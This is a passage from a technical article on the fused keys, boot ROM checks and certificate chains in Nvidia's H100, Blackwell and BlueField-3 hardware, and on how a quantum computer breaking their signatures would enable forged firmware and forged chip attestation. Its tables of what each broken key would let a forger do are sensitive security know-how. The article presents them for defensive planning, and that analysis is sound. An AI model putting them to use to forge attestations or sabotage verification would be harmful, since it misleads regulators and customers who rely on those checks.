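# Permanent Cryptographic Keys in Deployed AI Chips and the Post-Quantum Transition

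## How an AI chip proves what it is

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic behind machine-learning models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors are the best-known kind. The chip also contains a small security processor. At start-up, this processor performs *secure boot*, checking that the firmware (the software that operates the chip itself) comes from the vendor. Later, on request from elsewhere on the network, it produces an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying the chip and the firmware it is running. Whoever checks the attestation is the *verifier*.

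A bank that rents accelerators in someone else's data centre may want proof of what the chips are before it sends customer records. Some proposals for governing AI need that proof even more, because regulators or foreign governments would have to learn about chips they never physically inspect. The proof is only as reliable as the cryptography behind it, and some of that cryptography is built into the silicon at the factory and stays there for the life of the chip.

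### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a memo or a 30-megabyte firmware image, and changing one letter of the memo changes about half of those bits. The function uses no secret, so anyone can compute the hash. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three security requirements. It must be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash (collision resistance), an input that gives a chosen hash (pre-image resistance), or a different input that matches the hash of a given one (second pre-image resistance). Anyone who stores the 32-byte hash of a firmware image can therefore detect a later change to the image by hashing it again and comparing the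 results.

A file's hash doesn't show who made the file. To prove that, the maker needs a *key pair*, which consists of a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The maker combines the private key with the file's hash to produce a *digital signature*, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A *certificate* is a signature on someone else's public key, attesting that the key belongs to, for example, chip number 4711. A *certificate authority* (CA) holds the key used to sign certificates.

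Much of the signing in current hardware uses elliptic curves. Here the private key is a whole number d, the public key is a point Q on a curve, and the relation between them is

Q = dG

where G is a fixed point that everybody knows, and dG means G added to itself d times under a special rule for adding points. A toy version fits on paper. Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with all arithmetic modulo 17, and start from G = (5, 1). Then 2G = (6, 3), 3G = (10, 6), 4G = (3, 1), and so on until the twentieth multiple, which is G again. Somebody who picks d = 7 publishes Q = (0, 6). To recover the 7, a stranger writes out the multiples of G until (0, 6) turns up.

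On a real curve the list has about 2²⁵⁶ entries. The owner of d can compute Q in a few hundred operations by using repeated doubling (G, 2G, 4G, 8G and so on) instead of stepping through the list. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for recovering d from Q on an ordinary computer. The best general method on a well-chosen curve needs about 2¹²⁸ additions, which would take a billion machines, each doing a billion additions per second, roughly ten trillion years. Mathematicians have looked for a faster method for decades without finding one, but nobody has proved that it's impossible.

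The signature scheme on top of this, ECDSA, is short enough to write down. To sign a file with hash e, the signer picks a fresh random number k, takes r to be the x-coordinate of the point kG, and computes

s = (e + rd) / k

with all arithmetic modulo n, the length of the list of multiples. The signature is the pair (r, s). The checker, who has Q but not d, computes (e/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, that sum equals kG, so its x-coordinate has to come out as r. Nothing in the check depends on who did the signing or where. As Koch, Krenn and Hofer (2025), in *QoeSiGN*, a study of legally binding electronic signatures, point out, anyone who has the signing key can craft a signature on the owner's behalf.

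### What a quantum computer would break

Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, finds the private key d from the public key Q. It uses the function f(a, b) = aG + bQ. Because Q = dG, raising a by d and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the values of f repeat with step (d, −1). Finding that step reveals d. The table of values is too large for an ordinary computer to find the repetition in practice, but a quantum computer can find it with fairly little computation.

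RSA, the other common signature scheme, can be broken the same way. Its public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. The powers of a number modulo N also repeat, and the primes can be calculated from the period. Longer keys do not help much against Shor's algorithm. Going from a 256-bit to a 384-bit curve raises the ordinary attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁹², but the work for Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so it only triples or quadruples.

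Hash functions are far less vulnerable to quantum attacks. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026), Grover's algorithm halves a hash's security level in bits against pre-image search, while the best quantum attack on collisions barely improves on the ordinary one. A 256-bit hash thus keeps about 128 bits of strength against pre-image search, which is still out of reach, but the paper recommends SHA-384 or longer for margin. Long symmetric secrets also remain secure. They are random numbers with no public key for Shor's algorithm to attack, and Grover's algorithm leaves a 256-bit secret with 128 bits of strength.

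So quantum computers threaten the signatures, but *post-quantum signatures*, which no known quantum attack breaks, already exist. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, and LMS relies only on a hash function. These signatures are larger than current ones. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve.

No machine can run the attack on real keys yet. Help Net Security's *Crypto industry may be running out of time to prepare* (2026) reports Google's estimate that a quantum computer, which nobody has built, could break an elliptic-curve key in under half an hour. Heffernan (2026) also states that today's keys are still safe in *Quantum Computing in November 2026*, an article that promotes a post-quantum product and so has no commercial reason to play down the threat.

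### The parts nobody can change

The *boot ROM* holds the first code a chip runs after power-on. Its instructions are part of the circuit pattern, so not even the vendor can change them after manufacture. *Fuses* are bits that start as 0 and that a pulse of current can permanently set to 1. They hold values that differ from chip to chip or are determined after the circuit pattern is fixed, such as a private key, the hash of the vendor's public key, or a counter of firmware versions. The rest of the chip's code is *mutable firmware*, which the vendor can replace after sale. It is stored in rewritable memory or loaded from the host computer at each start.

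A chip's start-up code and private key are made permanent because an attacker can change anything the owner can, and in attestation the owner may well be the attacker. An owner who could rewrite the start-up code could make it skip the signature check, and one who could rewrite the private key could give a hundred chips the same identity. If the vendor allowed only authorised changes, some other code would have to check the authorisation, and that code would need protecting in turn. The chain has to end at something nobody can alter. Engineers call this the *root of trust*, which D'Onghia and Lioy define as a component that everyone assumes will behave as expected.

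Barker and colleagues write that functions in an integrated circuit are well protected because nobody can change them, but that this also means fixing a design error or adopting a new algorithm requires a new chip. They name one exception, the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after deployment.

### Starting up and answering a challenge

Suppose a vendor with one certificate authority (CA) makes a hypothetical accelerator called the Tern. At the factory, the vendor burns three things into the chip's fuses: the hash of the vendor's firmware-signing public key, a version counter set to zero, and a random private key that no other chip has, called the *device identity key*. Before the chip ships, the CA signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to the chip's serial number.

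1. The security processor begins executing the boot ROM.
2. The boot ROM loads the firmware image. The image contains the code, a version number, the vendor's public key and a signature.
3. The boot ROM hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. This stops an attacker from supplying a key of his own. (Storing the hash and not the key saves fuses.)
4. The boot ROM hashes the code and version number and checks the signature with the public key.
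5. The boot ROM compares the version number with the fuse counter, so that nobody can bring back an old release with a known hole in it.
6. If everything matches, the boot ROM passes control to the firmware, which checks the next piece of software in the same way. If anything fails, the chip halts.

This process, called secure boot, has to happen in many places on a server because the machine contains many chips with their own firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, therefore wrote its secure-boot guide to cover all mutable firmware in the system's devices.

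Secure boot protects the chip, but an outsider learns nothing from it. So before step 6, the Tern's boot ROM also generates a new key pair, the *attestation key*, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of the firmware it has just loaded. Recording a hash of each piece of software before running it is known as *measured boot*. D'Onghia and Lioy stress that secure boot halts on a bad result, whereas measured boot only records it. The boot ROM then hands the attestation key to the firmware and blocks access to the identity fuses until the next restart.

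A verifier in another country wants to know what this chip is, so she picks a random number, the *nonce*, and sends it to the chip. The Tern's firmware uses the attestation key to sign a short report containing the nonce, and returns the report with the attestation certificate and the factory certificate. The verifier already has the CA's public key. She uses it to check the factory certificate, which gives her the device identity public key. She uses that key to check the attestation certificate, which gives her the attestation public key and the firmware hash, and then uses the attestation public key to check the report. She also checks that the nonce is the one she sent and that the firmware hash is on her list of acceptable releases. Without the nonce, the owner could record one genuine report, load different firmware, and replay the report for years.

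| Key | Who holds the private half | What it signs | Can the vendor replace it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Vendor | Firmware images | No, its hash is in the fuses |
| CA key | Vendor | Certificates for device identity keys | Yes, if verifiers accept the new one |
| Device identity key | The chip, in fuses | Certificates for attestation keys | No |
| Attestation key | The chip, in memory | Attestation reports | The chip makes a new one at each start |

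The verifier has learned only that something with access to the Tern's private key, d, answered her just now. She concludes that it was the Tern because the key is supposed to exist nowhere else. But the factory certificate contains the public key, Q, and every verifier who ever checked the Tern has a copy. Anyone who can compute d from Q can give the same answers without the Tern. Real chips have longer certificate chains, but their proofs still depend on no one being able to compute a private key from its public key.

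### Crypto-agility, and where it is hardest to get

Cryptographic algorithms have failed before, and engineers call the ability to replace them *crypto-agility*. Nelson (2011), in *Crypto-Agility Requirements for Remote Authentication Dial-In User Service (RADIUS)* (RFC 6421), defines it as "the ability of a protocol to adapt to evolving cryptography and security requirements". That definition covers only protocols, such as RADIUS, which checks network log-ins. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the term to hardware and firmware, defining it as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and keeping operations going. NIST released the final text of their paper on 19 December 2025 and, according to its catalogue entry, replaced it with an updated version dated 29 June 2026. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026) finds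 no unified definition in the literature. The model it examines has five levels, and the lowest, where agility is "not possible", is for hard-coded cryptography. A boot ROM with a single signature algorithm fits that level.

Cryptographic transitions have been slow even in easier settings. Barker and colleagues count 23 years for the move from the Triple DES cipher to its successor, AES. The minimum RSA key size rose from 1,024 bits in 2000 to 2,048 in 2013, and they note that a device with a fixed key size has to be replaced if the minimum rises past it during the device's lifetime. In secure boot, they write, the public key and the program that checks signatures cannot be updated, so the signature scheme has to stay secure for the life of the device. They advise choosing the most conservative variant of each function when such hardware is designed, which is sound advice for new chips but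 doesn't help existing ones.

Changing algorithms is harder in a root of trust than in a network protocol for two further reasons. First, agility includes switching the old algorithm off. Nelson allows legacy mechanisms only until they are compromised, and requires secure ones from then on, even if this breaks backward compatibility. Two servers can do that with a configuration change. A boot ROM that accepts elliptic-curve signatures will go on accepting them unless its designers included, before manufacture, a second algorithm and a fuse that disables the first. Second, a chip can recognise an authorised change only by checking a signature, and the check it has uses the old algorithm. Once that algorithm is broken, an attacker's counterfeit update can pass the same check as the vendor's genuine repair.

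Most of today's accelerators were deployed with elliptic-curve or RSA checks in parts that nobody can rewrite. If one of those algorithms is broken, what happens to the chip and to everyone who relies on its attestation?

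## Which cryptographic parts of today's AI chips are permanent

A vendor can replace a broken algorithm in mutable firmware, but not one that the boot ROM uses or one whose key is in the fuses. The Tern had one security processor and a short list of keys because it was meant only to illustrate the principle. Real accelerators have several security processors and more certificates, and their makers publish only part of the design.

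Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip of the Hopper generation, is the best one to examine because outside researchers have already studied it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, MLSys 2026) reconstructs its *confidential-computing* mode, in which the chip encrypts its traffic and attests its own state so that a customer need not trust whoever runs the data centre. Working on a server with eight H100s, the researchers added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver (the program on the host computer that controls the chip), loaded modified libraries to watch the closed parts, and extracted the attestation reports and certificates. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents and white papers. They observed the certificates directly but mostly inferred which processor does what inside the chip, because its firmware is closed and they could not watch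 it run.

### How an H100 starts

Three small processors inside the H100 handle security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, from its own boot ROM. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the firmware that manages the rest of the chip. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles much of the confidential computing, probably including attestation. Some boards add an *external root of trust*, a separate chip that checks another chip's firmware before letting it start. For the H100, this is Microchip's CEC1736.

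The order is external root of trust, FSP, GSP, and then SEC2. Gu and colleagues take it from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum. Both the external chip and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the external check dates to Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and is meant to detect whether Nvidia has since revoked the firmware. However, the engineer lists the external chip only "if present", and a board without it relies on the boot ROM alone.

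By the time the driver loads on the host computer, the FSP has finished its own secure boot. The driver then brings in the rest:

1. The driver copies two firmware images into the host's ordinary memory. One is GSP-FMC (the letters stand for "first mutable code"), the other GSP-RM, the resource manager.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of GSP-FMC, its hash, a public key and a signature.
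3. The FSP copies GSP-FMC and checks the signature.
4. GSP-FMC starts, copies GSP-RM into the chip's memory and checks it in turn.
5. The GSP runs GSP-RM and manages the chip from then on.

Nvidia usually bundles both images with its driver, so a new driver brings new images, and they are among the least permanent parts of the chip.

SEC2's place at the end of the list is the least certain part of the account, because the GSP hands over to it inside the hardware. Gu and colleagues also read Nvidia's driver as showing that SEC2 can start the GSP from Blackwell on, the generation after Hopper, which would reverse the order. According to source code comments in nova-core, a newer open-source Linux driver from Nvidia (2026), SEC2 plays no part in starting either generation. Nvidia's accounts of which processor handles attestation also differ. A 2023 conference talk assigned it to the FSP, while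 the patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. It could matter for permanence, because the signing algorithm might be replaceable if its code is in firmware but can never be replaced if it is in ROM.

### The fused key and the certificates above it

The best-documented permanent part is the device identity key. Nertney describes it as an "ECC-384" key pair unique to each device, meaning that it uses a 384-bit elliptic curve. The curve is presumably P-384, the standard American curve of that length, but the white paper gives only the curve's size. During manufacture, Nvidia burns the private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key. Gu and colleagues add that only SEC2 can read the fused key.

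Where the Tern made a fresh random attestation key at each start, the H100 calculates its key, according to Gu and colleagues, from a secret in the fuses and the measurements (hashes) of the firmware:

attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Nertney confirms that the chip generates the attestation key deterministically at each full reset. The same firmware on the same chip always produces the same key, while altered firmware produces a different one and so cannot use the genuine release's key. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard, is built on the same idea. The chip does not store the attestation key permanently, but derives it from a fused secret that nobody can change. It is unclear whether that secret is the identity key itself or a separate value.

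When a verifier asks an H100 to identify itself, it receives five certificates. Gu and colleagues intercepted them on their test machine:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The chip, with its device identity key | The chip |
| Device Identity | The device identity key | Nvidia's Provisioner CA | The chip |
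| Provisioner | The Provisioner CA's key | Nvidia, presumably with the Model key | The driver |
| Model | The key for the chip model | Nvidia, presumably with the root key | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key | Itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row guards against an attacker who controls the driver and could otherwise supply their own root certificate and a matching chain. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It requests the attestation report only after these checks. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

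The verifier also needs the correct hashes for comparison. It downloads them from another Nvidia server in signed lists called Reference Integrity Manifests, which have their own certificate chain and a separate root. Successful verification therefore depends on two signature chains, and only the device's chain includes a key in the chip.

A certificate is a public file that isn't physically tied to the chip. Nertney notes that a verifier can fetch the Device Identity Certificate from the device or look it up in Nvidia's identity service, using an identifier embedded in every chip. Nvidia could sign a new certificate for an old H100, under a new CA with a new algorithm, and publish it through that service. The new certificate would still have to contain the same 384-bit public key, because the matching private key is in the chip's fuses.

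In confidential mode the chip also encrypts data. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at a common key over a line that others can read, and derive their working keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these working keys on an H100. The encryption uses AES with 256-bit keys. The AES engines are circuits and as permanent as the boot ROM, but their permanence is harmless because long symmetric keys withstand a quantum computer. Shor's algorithm breaks the Diffie-Hellman exchange, but the GSP's side of it probably runs in replaceable firmware.

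### RSA on Hopper, mostly elliptic curves on Blackwell

The H100's identity key uses an elliptic curve, but its firmware check uses RSA, at least at the step that the driver can see. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the message in step 2 above carries a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key and an RSA-3K signature. RSA-3K is RSA with a 3,072-bit modulus, so the modulus and each signature take up 384 bytes. The identity key and the SHA-384 hash are each 384 bits, not bytes.

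Shor's algorithm breaks RSA as well as elliptic-curve cryptography, so an inventory that lists only elliptic curves would miss the RSA signature check that controls which firmware an H100 runs.

The kernel documentation describes this procedure for both Hopper and Blackwell, but it is wrong for most Blackwell chips, which the driver's developers took a while to notice. In December 2025 the Nvidia developer John Hubbard (2025) confirmed on the kernel mailing list that the two generations use different versions of the start-up message, and added that their signature sizes differ too. One of his early patches gives the field lengths for one Blackwell chip with the comment "not 384!", but a few lines later a data structure still labels the same fields as RSA and gives them 384 bytes each. At the start of June 2026 another developer, Alexandre Courbot, still thought the signatures were RSA-3072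 and was surprised by a code comment that allowed for shorter ones. Hubbard (2026) replied on 2 June that he recalled shorter lengths on one of the chip generations but should verify it.

His colleague Timur Tabi (2026) settled the matter the next day by listing the lengths for each chip. The last column here is an inference from his numbers:

| Chip | Generation | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Scheme that fits |
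|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH100 | Hopper (the H100) | 384 | 384 | RSA-3072 |
| GB100 | Blackwell, data centre | 96 | 97 | ECDSA, 384-bit curve |
| GB10B | Blackwell | 384 | 384 | RSA-3072 |
| GB202 | Blackwell | 96 | 97 | ECDSA, 384-bit curve |
| GR100 | Rubin, by its name | 96 | 97 | ECDSA, 384-bit curve |

The 97-byte key length, which Tabi followed with five question marks, is standard for an uncompressed public key on a 384-bit elliptic curve. The key is a point with two 48-byte coordinates, and the usual format adds one byte in front to mark the point as uncompressed. An ECDSA signature on such a curve is a pair of 48-byte numbers, r and s, for a total of 96 bytes. Tabi doesn't name the scheme, and the lengths alone don't distinguish P-384 from other curves of the same size, but they rule out RSA-3072.

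Code for Nouveau, an older open-source driver, is consistent with this. In a snippet that Tabi (2025) quotes from a patch by Ben Skeggs, the GB100 has a 97-byte key and a 96-byte signature. Today's nova-core handles both schemes. Its file *fsp.rs* (2026), by Hubbard, reserves 384 bytes each for the key and the signature, lists RSA-3072 as the maximum, and pads shorter values with zeros.

Only a chip's own firmware files show what it checks, because the version number of the start-up message does not identify the scheme. A June 2026 patch by Hubbard assigns version 1 to Hopper and version 2 to both Blackwell families, GB10x and GB20x. The GB10B has lengths that match RSA, although its name would place it in the GB10x family.

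Blackwell's switch from RSA-3072 to a 384-bit curve for its firmware check raises the work of breaking it on an ordinary computer from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹⁹², but probably makes it easier to break on a quantum computer. The RSA modulus is eight times as long as the curve's key, and the number of steps in a quantum attack grows roughly with the cube of the length, so the attack on RSA would take about 8³ = 512 times as many steps. Each step takes more work on a curve, so the real gap is much smaller, but RSA is still harder to break. A quantum computer may therefore be able to break the firmware check on a Blackwell data-centre chip somewhat sooner than the one on an H100. This helps the H100 little overall, because its identity key is on a 384-bit curve anyway.

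### What the boot ROM itself checks

All these lengths are for GSP-FMC, the image in step 3. By then the FSP is running firmware that its boot ROM has already checked. The code that checks GSP-FMC could be in the boot ROM or in that firmware. If it is in the firmware, Nvidia could replace the RSA check with an update, provided the boot ROM accepts the update.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia can change the H100's key. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP verifies the signature against the public key that arrives in the message. If that were the only check, anyone could send their own key and signature. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something it already trusts, as the Tern's boot ROM compared the vendor's key with a hash in the fuses. Whether Nvidia can change the key depends on whether the H100 keeps that reference value in fuses, in ROM or in the FSP's firmware.

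The boot ROM checks a signature on the FSP's firmware, and this is the one check that Nvidia certainly cannot alter. The driver code does not show how it works, because the check finishes before the driver loads. It would be natural for Nvidia to use the same scheme there as for GSP-FMC, which is RSA-3072 on Hopper and ECDSA on most of Blackwell, but that is a guess. The uncertainty matters because the permanence of secure boot depends on this check more than on any other.

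The same gap makes it hard to tell whether Nvidia's newest chips check post-quantum signatures in ROM. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has what Nvidia calls third-generation confidential computing, with a protected environment that spans a whole rack. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists an Nvidia talk about attesting the dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one trusted system. Each of these chips that attests for itself adds a permanent key to the rack.

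In Tabi's list, the GR100 has a 96-byte signature. No post-quantum scheme that NIST has approved has signatures that short. Even the shortest LMS signature is longer than the 384 bytes the message reserves, and an ML-DSA signature would not fit in the whole message, which is 860 bytes long without headers in Hubbard's early patch. A few experimental schemes have signatures of about 96 bytes, but their public keys are many times longer than the GR100's 97 bytes. The signature that the driver passes to a Rubin chip is therefore almost certainly an elliptic-curve one. Nvidia could still have put a second, post-quantum signature inside the firmware image, where the driver would never handle it separately, or built a post-quantum check into the boot ROM for the FSP's firmware alone, but neither is confirmed. For planning, it seems wiser to treat Rubin as another generation with elliptic-curve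 checks until Nvidia documents something else.

Older accelerators also have permanent parts. On Ampere chips, SEC2 starts from a hardware boot ROM, and a separate program called the Booter then loads GSP-RM. Nertney traces the history back to the V100, whose firmware Nvidia authenticated with AES. Shor's algorithm does not threaten an AES check, but anyone who extracted the secret key from a chip could forge firmware that passes it. None of these older chips has the H100's confidential-computing mode, which Nvidia introduced with Hopper.

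### BlueField-3, the network card with six certificates

The networking and storage processors in AI servers also attest themselves. Nvidia's BlueField-3 is a common one. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes its certificate chain in more detail than any comparable document does for the H100. The chain's six levels, L1 to L6, are stored in three different places.

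L1 to L3 are part of the BlueField-3's software image, so a new image can replace them. Nvidia adds L4 during production and stores it in write-protected memory. Judging by its position, L4 is probably the certificate for the individual device, like the H100's Device Identity Certificate. The card generates L5 and L6 itself at every start and keeps them in volatile memory, which is erased when the power goes off. L5 contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable code, and L6 contains a SHA-384 hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The private key for L6 signs the measurements. Nvidia describes this arrangement as DICE.

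Write-protected memory is less permanent than a fuse, because its contents can change if someone removes the protection. Nvidia might be able to do that and an owner presumably can't, but the page doesn't confirm either. It also doesn't specify which signature algorithm the certificates use, or whether the key behind L4 is stored directly in fuses or derived from a fused secret.

Customers can install their own certificate chains in additional slots on the card. This lets a bank or a ministry vouch for the card without relying on Nvidia's CA. Whether such a chain could also introduce a new device key is a separate question. Nvidia runs a certificate service for its devices on its own servers, where it offers root certificates for the BlueField-3 and for the ConnectX-7, a network adapter.

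### Where each part lives

The parts of the H100 and the BlueField-3 fall into a rough order, from those that nobody can change to those that Nvidia changes on its own servers. "Inferred" marks a conclusion based on indirect evidence, either from the work of Gu and colleagues or from how the start-up message works.

| Part | Where it lives | Algorithm | Can Nvidia replace it after sale? | Basis |
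|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100: check of the FSP's firmware | Boot ROM | Unknown | No | Linux kernel documentation for the ROM, a forum post for the check |
| H100: AES engines | Circuits | AES-256 | No, and no need | Nertney |
| H100: device identity key | Fuses | 384-bit elliptic curve | No | Nertney |
| H100: secret behind the attestation key | Fuses | Not stated | No | Gu and colleagues |
| H100: reference value for Nvidia's firmware-signing key | Fuses, ROM or FSP firmware | Unknown | Depends on the place | Inferred |
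| External root of trust (Microchip CEC1736) | Separate chip on the board | Unknown | Not its built-in code | Forum post; permanence inferred |
| BlueField-3: L4 certificate | Write-protected memory | Not stated | Perhaps | Nvidia |
| H100: check of GSP-FMC | ROM or FSP firmware | RSA-3072 with SHA-384 | Depends on the place | Linux kernel documentation; place unknown |
| H100: attestation key | Calculated at each full reset | Elliptic curve, inferred | Changes with the firmware | Nertney, Gu and colleagues |
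| H100: session-key exchange | Driver and GSP firmware | Diffie-Hellman | Probably | Nertney; place inferred |
| H100: GSP-FMC and GSP-RM | Files that come with the driver | Nvidia's signatures protect them | Yes | Gu and colleagues |
| BlueField-3: L1 to L3 certificates | Software image | Not stated | Yes, with a new image | Nvidia |
| H100: Provisioner, Model and Root certificates | Driver files and the verifier's own copy | Not stated | Yes, if verifiers accept the new ones | Gu and colleagues |
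| Lists of correct hashes, revocation service | Nvidia's servers | Not stated | Yes | Gu and colleagues |

Among the permanent parts, only the device identity key is confirmed to be vulnerable to quantum attack, and it is also the best documented. The boot ROM's check is very likely vulnerable too, because a chip of that age would realistically use either RSA or elliptic curves. Most of the rest can be replaced or does not depend on public-key cryptography, but the replaceable parts get their authority from the permanent ones.

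### AMD, Intel, Google and Huawei

Gu and colleagues point out that the H100's confidential mode works only together with a similar feature of the server's main processor, such as AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX, which isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer. The program that checks the H100's certificates typically runs inside this virtual machine. If the main processor's own attestation fails, a remote customer can no longer tell whether that program can be trusted, so the permanent parts of the processor also matter for the H100's security.

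AMD and Intel both document their attestation keys. AMD's server processors sign attestation reports with a key they derive from a chip-unique secret and the version numbers of the installed security firmware. It is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, which AMD certifies with 4,096-bit RSA keys. Intel's processors also derive their key from a fused secret and firmware versions, but use a 256-bit curve, as do Intel's certificates up to its root.

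The H100's fuses hold the private half of an elliptic-curve key, whereas the fuses in the AMD and Intel designs hold a random secret from which code on the processor calculates such a key. A quantum attacker could recover the calculated key from its public half, but not the secret. The vendors could therefore derive a post-quantum key from the same secret if they are able to change the code that does the calculation. Which signatures the processors' boot ROMs check on their own firmware is a separate question.

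Google's servers contain Titan, a security chip Google designed as the machine's root of trust. For the TPU, Google's AI accelerator, it has not been established which signature algorithm protects start-up or whether each chip has a fused identity key. The same is true of Huawei's Ascend, the best-known Chinese accelerator. These gaps don't mean that the chips are quantum-safe or that either company is keeping the information secret. A regulator who wanted to rely on attestation from a TPU or an Ascend would first need this information from the manufacturer, ideally starting with the algorithm in the boot ROM.

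## Forged firmware and forged identities after the signatures are broken

An attacker who can compute private keys from public ones can do different damage depending on which key they compute. With the vendor's firmware-signing key, they can make a real chip run unauthorised firmware, which defeats secure boot. This is *forged firmware*. With a chip's identity key or a CA key, they can sign a valid attestation report on an ordinary computer with no genuine chip present, which defeats attestation. This is *forged identity*. Either attack can happen without the other.

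### Why a fresh challenge does not help

The verifier's nonce prevents the replay of old reports, but it doesn't stop a forger who has computed the chip's signing key, because he can sign the new nonce and reply at once. A correct reply proves that someone with the key answered after the verifier sent the nonce, and only the chip could do that before the signature scheme was broken.

A deadline for the reply doesn't help either, because the forger computes the private key once, in advance, and can then answer any number of challenges. A quantum computer that takes weeks to break each key is therefore fast enough. Valsorda (2026) makes this point about slower quantum computer designs in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, writing that even one broken key a month can be catastrophic.

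The rest of the verifier's checks have the same weakness. Version 3.0 of Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that the company's verification software returns, has 31 entries for each GPU, including whether the nonce matches, whether the report's signature and the certificates are valid, whether the firmware hashes match the reference values, and whether secure boot is on. The software determines all of these from data it receives over a network, so a forger with the right keys can supply data that passes.

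### What each key would give a forger

Today, an attacker who wants a chip's private key has to extract it from the silicon. Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its internal wiring, from their threat model because these attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Once the signatures are broken, an attacker can compute the private key from the public key without physical access to the chip.

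The table covers an H100-style certificate chain and the keys that sign the reference values, revocation responses and firmware. Each entry in the last column is for an attacker who has broken only that row's key.

| Key | What a forger could do with it | Chips that one break affects | Access to a real chip needed? | What the verifier would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root CA key | Create new CAs and any number of chips under them | Every chip under that root | No | A valid chain, possibly through unfamiliar CAs |
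| Intermediate CA key (Model or Provisioner) | Certify any number of invented chips | Every chip of the model, or every chip that the Provisioner CA certified | No | A valid chain for a chip that the vendor never made |
| Device identity key | Impersonate one chip and claim any firmware for it | One | No | A known chip that passes every check |
| Attestation key | Sign reports for one chip on one firmware release | One | No | A known chip running that release |
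| Reference-measurement key | Put the hash of unauthorised firmware on the approved list, or leave genuine hashes off it | Every chip of the product | Yes, to run the firmware; also control over what the verifier downloads | Hashes that match |
| Revocation-answer key | Report a revoked certificate as good, or a good one as revoked | Every chip whose certificates the service answers for | No, but control over the verifier's connection | "Good" or "revoked", as the forger likes |
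| Firmware-signing key | Make real chips run unauthorised firmware | Every chip that accepts the key | Yes, or control of the host computer | A wrong hash if it asks for attestation, nothing if it does not |

The attestation key is worth breaking even though it belongs to one chip and changes with the firmware. On an H100 the same firmware always produces the same key, so a forger who has computed it can use it for as long as verifiers accept that release. Nvidia's software checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the report, which confines the forger to one release, but that is presumably the release he wants to claim anyway. The Tern creates a new attestation key at every start, but it would be no better protected, because the certificate for last year's key still has a valid signature and nothing in it shows that the chip has restarted since.

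The reference-measurement key signs the list of firmware hashes that count as correct, rather than the reports themselves. For its network devices, Nvidia signs these reference values through a three-level chain, with a root and then a CA and a signer for each product. It offers its GPU reference values from one central repository and presents it as an advantage that organisations need not keep their own. Once the signatures are broken, however, a verifier that keeps no list of its own has to accept any list with a valid signature, including a forged one.

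An attacker who broke the key that signs Nvidia's revocation answers could tell a verifier that a revoked certificate is still good. Nvidia's service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for a certificate. The sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* has an ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve and is valid for one day. The certificate for the key that signed it is valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026 and includes a marker telling software not to check whether that certificate has itself been revoked. It was issued by Nvidia's reference-value CA for the H100's chip, which also issued the certificate whose status the sample reports. Someone who broke that CA's key could therefore issue certificates both for a signer of false reference values and for a responder that confirms the signer's certificate is good.

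According to Nvidia's *Releases* (2025), one service reports the revocation status of both the device certificates and the reference values for H100s and NVSwitches (the chips that link GPUs together). When the verification software finds a revoked certificate in a GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. A forger who could make a competitor's chips appear revoked could therefore also sabotage the competitor without physical access to the chips.

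Many customers never check a report themselves. Nvidia runs a remote service that checks it for them and returns a signed token with the verdict. Intel (2026) describes how its own attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia, checks the certificate on the returned token, and embeds the verdict in an Intel token. Anyone who could forge these tokens would not need the chip, its certificates or the reference values. Intel's sample token expires after 300 seconds, but a forger could sign a new one. However, the token keys are on servers, so the companies can replace them without changing the chips.

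### One CA key against a thousand device keys

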